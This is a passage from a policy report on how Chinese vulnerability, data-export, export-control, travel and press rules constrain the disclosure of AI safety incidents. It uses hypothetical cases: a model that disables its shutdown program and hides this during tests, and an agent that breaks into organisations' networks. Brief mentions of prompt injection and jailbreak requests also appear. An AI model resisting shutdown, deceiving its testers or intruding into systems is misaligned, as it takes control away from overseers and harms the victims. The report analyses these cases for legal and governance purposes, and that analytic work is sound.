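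The state security ministry also runs its own database, which 151 cybersecurity companies supported in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for every member and estimated that the companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. The estimate depends on every company meeting its quota. The membership scheme also began before the 2021 provisions, so these figures don't measure what the provisions changed.

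The fall in published flaws is better evidence of change. Between 2018 and 2020, the emergency response centre published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso think the centre was waiting for patches before publishing, and that MIIT was not telling the makers about the flaws, since they would otherwise have issued patches. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rules told them that it reported flaws in its products to MIIT but heard nothing back about those that others had found, and that it was receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

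This evidence comes from only one database and one company, but it is consistent. Microsoft also reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso were more cautious, noting that less than a year of data was too little to establish a trend. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids agencies to use information from their cybersecurity work for anything except safeguarding cybersecurity, but an intelligence agency could interpret that phrase broadly.

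The system may also have helped defenders. If security firms can see the reports, they can learn to detect attacks on a flaw before a patch exists, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that firms had this access.

Later figures don't show how much the provisions reduced reporting to foreign makers. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* found that Chinese researchers contributed 27% of the vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. The figure shows how much foreign companies have gained from Chinese research, but it combines years before and after the provisions. Other policies also affected the numbers. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese experts from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, and American sanctions had reduced reports from some Chinese firms before the provisions existed.

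### When an AI flaw is a vulnerability

The provisions already cover some flaws in AI products, because these products contain ordinary software. They are harder to apply when the danger comes from the model's behaviour.

| What the developer finds | Do the vulnerability rules fit? |
|---|---|
| A bug in the server software lets strangers read users' chats | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send its user's files to an attacker | Probably, because an attacker can exploit the weakness |
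| A cleverly worded request makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Arguably, though the rules on illegal content fit better |
| A model disables the program meant to shut it down, with no attacker involved | Poorly |
| A model is very good at finding flaws in other software | The ability is not a vulnerability, but each flaw it finds may be |

In September 2025 China's national emergency response centre announced the results of a public bug hunt on Chinese AI products, which counted flaws specific to large language models alongside ordinary bugs. But when Cary and Del Rosso mapped MIIT's system in 2023, none of its five databases was specifically for AI. They covered general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps. A developer could submit a flaw in an AI product to the general database, but its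 reports are built around a product version and an attack method, which makes them poorly suited to describing a model that deceives its testers.

MIIT could stretch the word "vulnerability" to cover such a model. It could reach the same result more easily through Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, which refers to "other risks" as well as vulnerabilities. However, the two-day deadline and the detailed limits on publishing apply to vulnerabilities.

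The case in the last row of the table may cause the most practical trouble. Chinese policymakers have wanted to automate the search for software flaws since at least 2017, when they launched competitions to do so. The head of the security company Qihoo 360 called the technology an "assassin's mace", meaning a decisive weapon, and said vulnerabilities should stay in China. AI systems can now do much of this work, but the provisions make no allowance for a system that finds hundreds of flaws overnight. A developer has two days to report all the flaws found in its own products. If the flaws are in other companies' products, the developer has to find and warn many makers, and in the meantime must not share the flaws with any foreign party other than those makers.

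### Flaws that nobody can patch

The publication rules assume that the maker will eventually fix the flaw. This is usually realistic for ordinary software, because an engineer can find the faulty code, replace it and check that the attack no longer works. But a model's tendency to resist shutdown is not in any one line of code. The developer can retrain the model, but this may change other behaviour or teach the model to hide the tendency during tests, so a model that later passes the test may still have the flaw.

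If regulators applied the 2021 provisions literally, an outside researcher might have to wait for a fix that never came. The developer could also present a partial measure, such as a filter or a second model that watches the first, as a fix, which would give it considerable control over when the researcher could publish. Z.AI delayed the release of a model with strong hacking ability, but once a company has published an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone running one can ignore a safer version.

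The ban on exaggeration is also harder to apply to AI. Security researchers have a standard scoring system for software flaws, and although they argue about individual scores, they roughly agree on what makes a flaw critical. Experts have no such agreement about loss of control. If a model sabotages its shutdown program, one expert may see an early warning of catastrophe and another an artefact of a badly designed test. The ban covers only deliberate exaggeration, so an honest researcher should be safe in principle, but publishing the more alarming interpretation would still be risky.

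Secrecy also does more harm when several companies have the same problem. Rival laboratories train their models in similar ways, so a tendency that appears in one model may well appear in others, and the other laboratories would learn more from a description of how it arose than from a patch for another company's model. The provisions would let a company warn its own suppliers and customers, which would be useful if an app maker found a problem in the model underneath its product, but they do not require companies to warn competitors.

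### Cases A and B under the vulnerability rules

In Case A, the provisions probably don't apply, because no attacker is involved and the company has not provided the model to anyone. If MIIT interpreted them more broadly, the developer would have two days to report to MIIT's platform. MIIT would then pass the report to the police and the emergency response centre, so three agencies would know about the model, but the public would find out only if the developer chose to publish.

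The rules matter more in Case B, because an agent that breaks into four organisations has probably exploited vulnerabilities. If it entered the power company and the company in Singapore through the same unknown flaw in a widely used program, the developer's logs would contain details of that flaw. The developer would be allowed to tell the program's maker, in China or abroad, and after Log4j it would be wise to tell MIIT at the same time. The developer would not be allowed to publish details of weaknesses in the power company's network while the network is in use.

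Because the company in Singapore is a foreign organisation and did not make the program, the provisions, read literally, forbid the developer from telling it how the agent got in until the flaw is public. The developer could tell the company that a break-in had occurred, and perhaps which machines to disconnect. The company would then have to either wait for the program's maker to issue a patch or work out the rest from its own records.

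## Legal limits on sharing findings with foreign researchers and regulators

China's ban on sending unpublished software flaws abroad is narrower than its rules on exporting data and technology. How those rules apply depends on what a developer sends and who receives it. A developer can usually send a foreign laboratory a written summary of a dangerous finding without asking for permission, but may need an export licence to send the model's weights (its trained parameters). If the recipient is a foreign regulator, the developer may need official approval to send the summary, the weights, the logs of the tests behind the finding, or users' conversations with the model.

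### Test logs and important data

Under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, a company must pass a CAC security assessment before it exports important data. The law sets stricter rules for core data, meaning data related to national security, the most important parts of the economy or major public interests.

Companies often could not tell which of their data counted as important. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the export rules in its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. Companies must still identify their important data, but they need not apply for an assessment unless a ministry or local authority has told them or publicly announced that the data is important. Under Article 3, data from academic cooperation and international trade is also exempt from the export procedures if it contains no personal information or important data.

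Logs from an isolated test environment mostly record commands and the model's output, so the developer can normally send them abroad. Logs in which an agent has mapped a power company's network are much more likely to be "important data", because they could help someone attack critical infrastructure.

An assessment is too slow for an emergency. Provincial officials have five working days to check the application. The national CAC then has seven working days to accept it and another 45 to decide, and it can extend the 45-day period. A developer that applied the day after discovering a problem might wait more than 11 weeks. If it sent important data abroad without an assessment, regulators could fine it up to 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million in serious cases.

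### User conversations

The 2024 provisions also raised the thresholds for personal information. The table lists the thresholds now in force for a company that is not a critical infrastructure operator, based on the number of people whose information it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Kind of information | People | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 100,000 | None |
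| Ordinary | 100,000 to just under 1 million | Standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
| Ordinary | 1 million or more | CAC security assessment |
| Sensitive | Fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract, or certification |
| Sensitive | 10,000 or more | CAC security assessment |

Sensitive information includes medical details, religious beliefs, financial accounts and anything about children under 14. People tell chatbots about all of these, so a developer that wanted to show a foreign researcher 50 conversations about self-harm would probably need the standard contract. It would also have to tell the users who would receive their information and, in most cases, get their separate consent, which a user who had been planning a crime with the model would be unlikely to give.

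The Personal Information Protection Law does not cover anonymised information, but removing a name from a long conversation may not hide who wrote it. A developer could instead paraphrase the conversations or write artificial ones that produce the same behaviour, which would often be as useful to a researcher.

Two exemptions from the export procedures could help in an incident. A company can skip the procedures when it must send personal information abroad in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. It can also skip them when returning information it collected abroad and processed in China, provided it has not added any Chinese personal information or important data. A chatbot company could therefore send European users' conversations back to Europe without an assessment.

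The CAC may be paying closer attention to chatbot conversations sent abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) repeats a Gizmodo report that the agency was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. That inquiry concerns commercial use of the prompts, but a developer that had recently faced one would probably be more reluctant to share chat logs with foreign researchers.

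### The AI export controls of October 2026

Sharing model weights also raises export-control questions because weights are technology as well as data. Liu, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, describe two overlapping systems in *AI 企业出海（三）*. One is a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts, and the other covers "dual-use" items, which have both military and civilian uses. They found that officials examining transfers of core AI technology were already looking beyond changes of ownership.

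China's export control catalogue already included some AI technology, such as algorithms that recommend content to individual users. CSET's translation of the July 2025 edition lists protecting human health or safety among the grounds for restricting an export, so the government could base controls on a model's danger as well as its commercial value.

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the proposed bans and licences are not yet in force. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately and will last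 until the new catalogue takes effect.

The ministries want to ban some exports and require a licence for others. The table's entries come from the ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) and from Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) in the magazine South Reviews.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban |
| Models that provide services after training on China's core data | Ban |
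| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Models that provide services after training on important data | Licence |
| Core technology of models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten | Licence |
| Agent technology that can plan 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 or more agents, or choose among 200 or more tools, at set success rates | Licence |

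The controls apply if any one of the three conditions in the row on core model technology is met. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is covered because it ranks in the top ten. The controls therefore cover most of the Chinese models whose failures would interest foreign safety researchers.

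The ministry told Xinhua that installing restricted technology abroad counts as an export, but giving foreigners access to a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) does not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported this exclusion. A British laboratory could test an unreleased Chinese model over the internet while the weights stayed on a server in Hangzhou. It could measure much of the model's behaviour, but it could not examine the model's internal workings or check that the developer had connected the laboratory to the right model.

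#### Open-weight release

The controls mostly exempt open-weight models. They do not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. For a new open release, the ministry promises an automatic licence, which permits export almost as soon as the company reports the release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that this applies to models above the 2 trillion threshold.

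DeepSeek and MiniMax have already used the temporary system. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that both had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for overseas use. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates the news to 22 October, six days after the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian was plainly trying to reassure foreign readers and did not name the models, but its report is good evidence that registration can be quick.

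The October draft is milder than some companies had feared. It sets no general limit on foreign access to the best Chinese models, though the ministries can change it before they adopt it. The commerce ministry had earlier discussed limiting such access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, which relied on Reuters. Those talks covered open-weight models and some that the companies had not yet released.

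#### Safety research

The ministry justified the controls partly on safety grounds. In answers to reporters, published by CCTV News as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), it spoke of keeping AI under human control and working with other countries to guard against loss of control. It mentioned no exemption for safety research, but it promised automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. Many Chinese safety projects could probably qualify for one of these licences.

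A written account of how a model resisted shutdown would not normally transfer any of the listed technologies. The temporary registration rules apply when a company transfers ownership of technology abroad, licenses its use there or comes under foreign control, and when the commerce ministry specifically requires registration. Emailing a description of a test result does none of these things, but giving a foreign laboratory the weights of a restricted model under a research licence clearly could fall under the rules.

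Cybersecurity research is an exception. To repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, a foreign laboratory may need the software that turns the model into a hacking agent. That software could count as AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which would need a licence, or as malicious code technology, which no licence would cover. A developer might therefore be able to tell foreigners that its model had broken into a network but not send them the software they needed to confirm it.

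The draft also creates an odd incentive, because a developer with a dangerous model above the threshold could get an automatic licence to publish the weights worldwide but might need an ordinary licence to share them privately with one foreign laboratory. The joint research exception reduces this problem, and API access avoids much of it. Officials would probably also object to a company publishing a model it knew was dangerous. Even so, the ministries would be sensible to add an explicit automatic licence for private safety testing before they finish the catalogue.

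### Article 36 of the Data Security Law

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Unlike the rules above, which depend mainly on what is shared, this ban depends on who receives the data, so it applies even if the data is not important, personal or secret. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal information.

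A company that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan, and officials can suspend the company's business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan each.

The law does not define "law enforcement body." The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly includes administrative enforcement by ordinary regulators, so the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, probably qualifies. The British AI Security Institute probably does not, because it researches and tests models without enforcing any law against their makers. A university clearly does not qualify.

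It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a report that a company must file on its own initiative. The article's first sentence is about how Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data, so a lawyer could argue that the ban applies only when a foreign body has asked for something. But the ban itself contains no such limit. The law also defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which would include a summary an engineer in Beijing had just written, so a cautious company would treat even that summary as covered.

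The article also does not name the authority that approves AI incident reports or set a deadline for that authority's decision. The developer could ask the CAC, but the CAC might consult the Ministry of Justice or the Ministry of State Security, and a foreign reporting deadline could pass while they discussed it.

### When Europe or California requires a report

A Chinese developer with enough computing power could owe reports in both places.

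| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
| What the developer must report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control that causes injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
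| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

The AI Act expressly covers companies outside the EU that put their models on the EU market. The Commission's voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. No Chinese company was on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories, but the act's reporting duty applies whether or not a company signs the code.

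California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses, wherever it is based, though state officials would find it hard to enforce the law against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. California's threshold is one of the conditions in the proposed Chinese export controls. A Chinese model large enough to trigger a Californian incident report would therefore almost certainly contain technology that would need an export licence under those controls. The report itself would need a licence only if it conveyed the technology.

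Suppose a Chinese chatbot causes a death in France, and its developer stores every conversation in China. European law requires a prompt report to the AI Office. If Article 36 applies, Chinese law forbids the developer from sending one without official approval. Chinese officials could resolve the conflict by approving the report quickly, and they might well want to. If they delayed, the company would probably wait, because it needs its Chinese business licences more than French users.

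Storing the records in Europe from the beginning would help, because Article 36 covers data stored in China. A subsidiary in Dublin could then report from its own servers. The AI Act already requires most non-European providers of such models to appoint an EU representative, who must keep the technical documentation available for the authorities. But engineers investigating a serious failure would probably work in China and store their notes and test results there. Moving these to Dublin just before a report was due would look like an attempt to avoid the law.

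There seems to be no public case of a Chinese developer withholding an AI incident report because of Article 36, though three disputes come fairly close.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this reply completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's argument was about European jurisdiction, so the case did not test Article 36.

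Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, argued in the EU's courts in 2024 that Chinese law prevented it from giving employees' emails stored in China to the European Commission. The General Court's president refused to suspend the Commission's demand. European judges are therefore unlikely to readily accept Chinese law as a reason for an AI developer to withhold information.

In the third dispute, China's Ministry of Justice found on 19 August 2026 that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction when it investigated the online retailer JD.com under its foreign subsidy rules. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin, explains that the finding concerned the cross-border methods the EU had used on Chinese entities. The case did not involve AI or a reporting duty, but it shows that Beijing will formally oppose a European regulator seeking information from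 a Chinese company. The European Commission's investigators could meet the same response if they demanded a Chinese AI developer's internal logs.

### Travel limits on AI staff

Travel restrictions can also limit what researchers share abroad. In early March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Later that month, The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports.

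Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, as did the main report from 2026. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had told more top AI people in the private sector that they needed permission to leave China. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, explains that some staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced this requirement since earlier in the year. Some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a complete ban, and it was unclear how many families the requirement covered.

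These reports agree with each other and fit with older controls on state company executives and scientists in sensitive fields, so the basic claim is probably true. But nobody has published an order setting out the requirement or a list of the people it covers, so it would be wrong to assume that an ordinary safety researcher at a Chinese start-up needs permission to attend a conference in London.

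The State Council published new exit rules in July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. According to Newtalk, officials can stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions sweeping and links them to the technology race with the United States.

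The case of Manus, a maker of AI agents, explains some of the official anxiety. According to Rong, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to the American company Meta. China's state planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The government was concerned about losing technology and talent, and there is no sign that it was trying to hide a dangerous model.

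The written exit rules could still prevent an engineer from leaving China if they gave restricted technology to a foreign colleague without the required licence, even if they had committed no secrecy offence. An employee who only wanted to describe a model's behaviour would have a much stronger legal position, but might not want to risk being stopped at the border.

### Scientific exchange that remains lawful

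Under these rules, Chinese researchers can still post ordinary safety papers on public servers, and many do. The proposed export controls exclude technology that is already public, so they would not apply to the technology in a paper once it is out. First publishing a new method for finding vulnerabilities is therefore slightly less protected than sharing it afterward. This gap probably matters only for unusually sensitive work, because the temporary registration rules do not list publishing a paper among the exports that companies must register.

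Chinese scientists also write joint reports with foreign researchers. China nominated a member of the expert panel for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. In May 2025, Chinese researchers helped write the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. These projects mostly review published evidence, not companies' unpublished test results.

Conferences in Shanghai avoid the travel problem, at least for the Chinese participants. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists issued a joint statement there on controlling advanced AI. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) of Fudan University produced *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report on trends in global AI governance, for a forum at the World AI Conference a year later. Foreign researchers may learn more from informal conversations at such events than from the official programme, but Chinese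 engineers have to follow the same rules on secrets and exports in those conversations as in email.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It presents itself as China's representative in talks with foreign institutes. China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, so the association gives those institutes a Chinese counterpart.

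The association could be a useful route for sharing test methods or a general warning, because its members know both Chinese and foreign laboratories. But it is not a regulator, and it has no evident power to make a company hand over a finding, approve a transfer under Article 36 or grant an export licence. A developer that sent a restricted model abroad through the association would still need the licence.

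The commerce ministry has also promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. This cooperation covers technology sharing, training and joint work on rules, and might eventually include safety tests. The easier exports would not help laboratories in countries outside the organisation.

### Cases A and B

In Case A, the developer wants to show a laboratory in London how its unreleased model disabled the shutdown program. It can send the summary and, after removing employees' names, probably the logs. The model has no users, so there are no user conversations to send. If the model is above one of the export thresholds, the developer must register before it licenses the weights for use in London, and would need a licence once the new catalogue is in force. It could instead let the British researchers run the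 shutdown test themselves through an API.

The developer probably has nothing to report in Europe, since the test harmed nobody. Its duty to report in California is less clear. SB 53 requires a covered developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. This applies even if the model is not on the market. The developer would not have to report the model for hiding what it had done during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If engineers noticed the same behaviour during ordinary training, the developer might have 15 days to tell California, and would need to decide whether the Office of Emergency Services was a law enforcement body under Article 36.

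Case B is harder because the developer's logs mix several victims' information. The company in Singapore wants to know what the agent did on its network. The developer can write it a summary, within the limits on sharing unpublished flaws, and can probably send the part of the log that concerns the company. It should first remove the power company's network details, which may be important data, and anything that identifies the user whose task started the break-in. If the company needs to know what that user requested, the developer can usually describe the request without naming the user.

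If the Singapore police ask for the same log, Article 36 applies and the developer needs approval to send any of it, even the part it could have sent to the victim. If the developer also offers the agent's underlying model in Europe, it may have to tell the AI Office about the damage in Singapore, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not require the harm to occur in Europe. It would need approval for that report too if the records were in China. The Singapore police could still examine the victim's own servers, and the victim could share those records with London, Brussels or anyone else without Chinese approval.

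## Controls on news reporting, online speech and employees who speak out

Unlike the company in Singapore, a victim, journalist or engineer in mainland China who wants to publish evidence of an AI incident must also deal with the rules on news and online speech. Officials wrote these rules with politics, disasters and rumours in mind, and have tolerated a good deal of reporting on companies whose products failed publicly. An employee who knows about a problem that nobody else has noticed is in a much weaker position than someone reporting on a public failure.

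### Licences, instructions and deletions

Under CAC rules in force since June 2017, a website needs a licence to publish news, which includes reports and commentary on public affairs and sudden events. Gathering news, reposting it and running a platform where others spread it each require a separate licence. Only established news organisations and companies they control can get a licence to gather news, and private investors may not take part in newsgathering. The CAC can order an unlicensed service to stop and fine it 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

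A developer that describes its own model on its own website is probably not running a news service. A technology blogger who interviews the victims of a rogue agent comes closer to running one. Many private accounts publish such material, though, and officials mostly leave them alone until it causes trouble.

Sites that repost news must take it from sources on a list kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In October 2021, the CAC issued a list of 1,358 outlets and dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigations. Caixin can still publish its own reporting on an AI company, but the big portals are not supposed to repost it.

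The Central Propaganda Department, its local branches and the CAC also tell editors what to cover and how. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, analysed more than 500 leaked instructions from the four years ending in 2017. The vast majority were restrictions, such as orders to delete an article, close a comment section or keep reporters away from an event. Others were orders to republish official copy, which would be an obvious way to handle a serious AI incident.

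Platforms do most of the deleting. Besides removing prohibited material, they must resist "undesirable" content under CAC rules from 2020. This includes improper comments on major accidents, though the rules do not define "improper". *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes censorship as work shared by the state and private companies, now aided by powerful AI systems. Deleting too much annoys a platform's users, but the platform may be summoned by regulators if it deletes too little. In 2025, local CAC offices called in representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026).

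### Leaked instructions about AI

The best-documented censorship instruction about AI restricted coverage of a Go match in Wuzhen in May 2017 between AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie. A leaked notice ordered that "no website, without exception, may carry a live stream", according to IBTimes UK, which took the wording from China Digital Times, an American website that archives Chinese censorship instructions. The notice also banned text commentary and photography, and required outlets to withdraw any broadcast they had already announced.

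Quartz could not identify who issued the notice, but journalists confirmed much of it. A video editor in Shanghai said her company had sent staff to Wuzhen and called them back after receiving the ban on 19 May. One journalist's publication had orders not to mention Google at all, while another could name the company but not cover its products. The reason for the ban was therefore probably Google, which had moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship. No comparable instruction about a dangerous model seems to have leaked.

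China Digital Times checks leaked instructions against Chinese official media to confirm that outlets followed them. The test is sensible but works best for instructions that leave a visible trace. The site warns that the wording it publishes may be inexact, because officials sometimes give instructions orally, and that a date may be when an instruction leaked rather than when officials issued it. It adds in a later note that some instructions apply only to one area or industry.

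The archive must miss many instructions. Freedom House found that leaks had fallen sharply by 2017, while it thought censorship was expanding. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China Digital Times published 718 instructions sent to a single video platform, LeTV, from 2017 to 2020. Those instructions took years to come out. A regulator's phone call to an AI laboratory would be even less likely to leak, because fewer people would know about it.

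### Penalties for false information

Someone who posts a false claim about an AI system could face punishment under several laws.

| Conduct | Main penalty |
|---|---|
| Deliberately spreading rumours that disturb public order | Up to 10 days' detention by the police |
| Fabricating or knowingly spreading false reports of dangers, disease, disasters or police matters, and seriously disturbing social order | Up to 3 years in prison, or 3 to 7 if the consequences are serious |
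| Fabricating and spreading claims that damage a company's or product's reputation, with heavy losses or other serious circumstances | Up to 2 years in prison |

The legislature added the offence in the second row to Article 291(1) of the Criminal Law in 2015. Human Rights Watch (2015) objected that the government could use it against people who merely shared information that differed from the official version. On a fair reading, an engineer who honestly misinterprets a log commits none of these offences. But the police are the first to decide what is false, and they may decide before anyone knows the truth. Wuhan police did this in January 2020 when they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what proved to be Covid-19.

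Police have already applied the rules to a claim about an AI accident. In August 2026 the police ministry publicised 14 cases of online rumours that harmed businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In one, police in Yangzhou said a man had invented a story that a self-driving vehicle hit a sanitation worker. He also claimed that a company had used AI to make a video of its car drifting. Most of the people involved in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

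The man may well have made the story up. But the police counted damage to the companies' reputations as part of the harm, and a bystander who sees a driverless van hit someone now has a reason to hesitate before posting about it.

### The Emergency Response Law

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) took effect on 1 November 2024. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents that occur suddenly and cause or may cause serious social harm. An AI agent that cut off a city's electricity could create such an emergency, but a laboratory test in which a model kept running after an instruction to stop almost certainly would not qualify.

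Article 7 requires governments to release information about emergencies promptly. It also bans anyone from fabricating or intentionally spreading false information about them. If officials find false or incomplete information that may affect social stability or economic order, they must promptly publish accurate information. *June 2024* (Changhao Wei, 2024) identifies this last duty as new. The duty could require a city to correct a developer's misleading account of an accident, but the article does not require the developer to publish an account.

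The revised law also bars officials from stopping others from reporting emergencies or telling them to delay, falsify or conceal reports. This should help information reach higher levels of government. Its failure to do so was a serious problem early in the Covid-19 outbreak.

Foreign journalists paid most attention to Article 8, on the press. *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies* (Aw, 2024) translated part of it as supporting the media in "control of discussions". This is misleading because the Chinese phrase, *yulun jiandu*, normally means scrutiny of those in power by the press and public. The English text of the law translates it as "supervision via public opinion". *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (China Daily, 2024) quotes a legislative official who also presented the law as supporting oversight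 by the press.

But Article 8 also requires governments to "guide" the media, and "guiding public opinion" is a common term for propaganda work in Chinese politics. Lee and Wang reasonably warned in *China tightens law on handling disasters including information flows* that this could tighten restrictions. Wei notes that Article 8 calls for a system of press interviews and coverage but gives no specifics. Without them, a reporter whom police turn away from an accident would struggle to enforce a right to be there.

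The legislature amended the law again in November 2026, so some details of the 2024 version may have changed.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

A 2025 car crash in which software was under suspicion tested these controls. On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The car's assisted-driving system had been steering until seconds before the impact.

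| Date in 2025 | What became known |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Chinese media publish reports and photographs of the burned car. Xiaomi publishes a statement, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, offers condolences that night. |
| 16 April | MIIT tells carmakers about stricter rules at a closed meeting, and a transcript reaches Reuters. |
| 16 May | An internal video of Lei discussing the crash leaks. |
| 19 September | The market regulator announces a recall of about 117,000 SU7s. |

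Xiaomi knew about the crash at least two days before it spoke publicly. The company formed a team on 30 March and had given its data to the police by 31 March, according to *China: Fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle claims three lives* (Valiyathara, 2025). The mother of one of the victims posted about the crash on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The Star's *Assisted driving tech in focus after fatal electric car crash in China* (2025) dates the first local press reports to 1 April. Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025) covered the company's statement the same day.

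Xiaomi said in a fairly detailed statement that the system had warned of an obstacle and slowed down, that the driver had taken over, and that the car had hit the barrier at about 60 miles per hour. But Xiaomi chose which data to publish, and outsiders could not check its account against the full record. The police had the data but do not seem to have published a finding on whether the software contributed to the deaths.

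Global Times' *Xiaomi CEO Lei Jun expresses condolences, pledges full cooperation* reported Lei's condolences on 1 April, so Caixin's *Xiaomi CEO Breaks Silence After Fatal SU7 Crash* (2025) is wrong to describe the leaked video as his first response. Lei was more candid in the video, telling employees that a storm of doubt, criticism and blame had hit the company.

There is no good evidence that officials ordered outlets to drop the story or that platforms removed posts about it. Either may have happened quietly in particular cases. But even state newspapers covered the crash, and Global Times credited a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper, so a general ban is very unlikely.

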